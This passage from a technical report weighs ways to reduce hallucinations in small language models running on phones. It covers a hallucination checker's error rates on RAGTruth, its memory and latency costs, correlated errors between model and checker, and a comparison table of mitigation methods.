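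On RAGTruth, the checker caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282, or 22%. It correctly accepted 13,649 supported claims but wrongly flagged about 1,500 others, a figure inferred from its balanced accuracy. So only about 40% of its warnings were correct, and an app that deleted every flagged sentence would remove more supported sentences than unsupported ones. Showing the source passage beside each flagged sentence would do less harm, if the user has time to read it.

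Such a checker would also be large and slow on a phone. At 4 bits per parameter, a 4B checker takes up about 2 GB, more than the 1.5B model whose answers it would check. HalluGuard reached its scores by reasoning before each verdict. If it generated 300 tokens per claim at 14 tokens per second, the speed of Nanbeige4.2-3B on an iPhone 17 Pro, each claim would add about 21 seconds. A checker that labels tokens directly could avoid most of that delay.

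A checker also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose 20% of a model's claims misstate the source and the checker misses 22% of unsupported claims. If the two kinds of error are independent, 4.4% of all claims will be undetected errors. If the same confusingly worded sentences mislead both models, the share will be higher, up to 20%. Two models from the same family seem especially likely to misread the same sentences. No published trial appears to pair a sub-2B model with a sub-2B checker and count the errors both miss. Even a perfect checker would approve an answer that accurately repeats a false passage.

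### What each method needs

| Method | Extra demands on the device | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Stored passages, an index and a longer prompt | The model lacks the fact |
| Fine-tuning or distillation | None after merging, but a separate set of adjustments for each task | The model handles a narrow task or its format badly |
| Training to abstain | None | The model guesses when it should decline |
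| Checking model | A second set of weights and at least one more pass per answer | The answer contradicts or goes beyond the source |

Memory may determine which mitigations an older phone can use. The weights alone of a 4-bit 1.5B model and a 4-bit HalluGuard would take about 2.8 GB, more than an iPhone 13 allows an app to use. The app could load the models one at a time, but each checked answer would take longer. The same phone could run a tuned 1.5B model with retrieval from a first-aid manual, but nothing would check whether its answers matched the manual.
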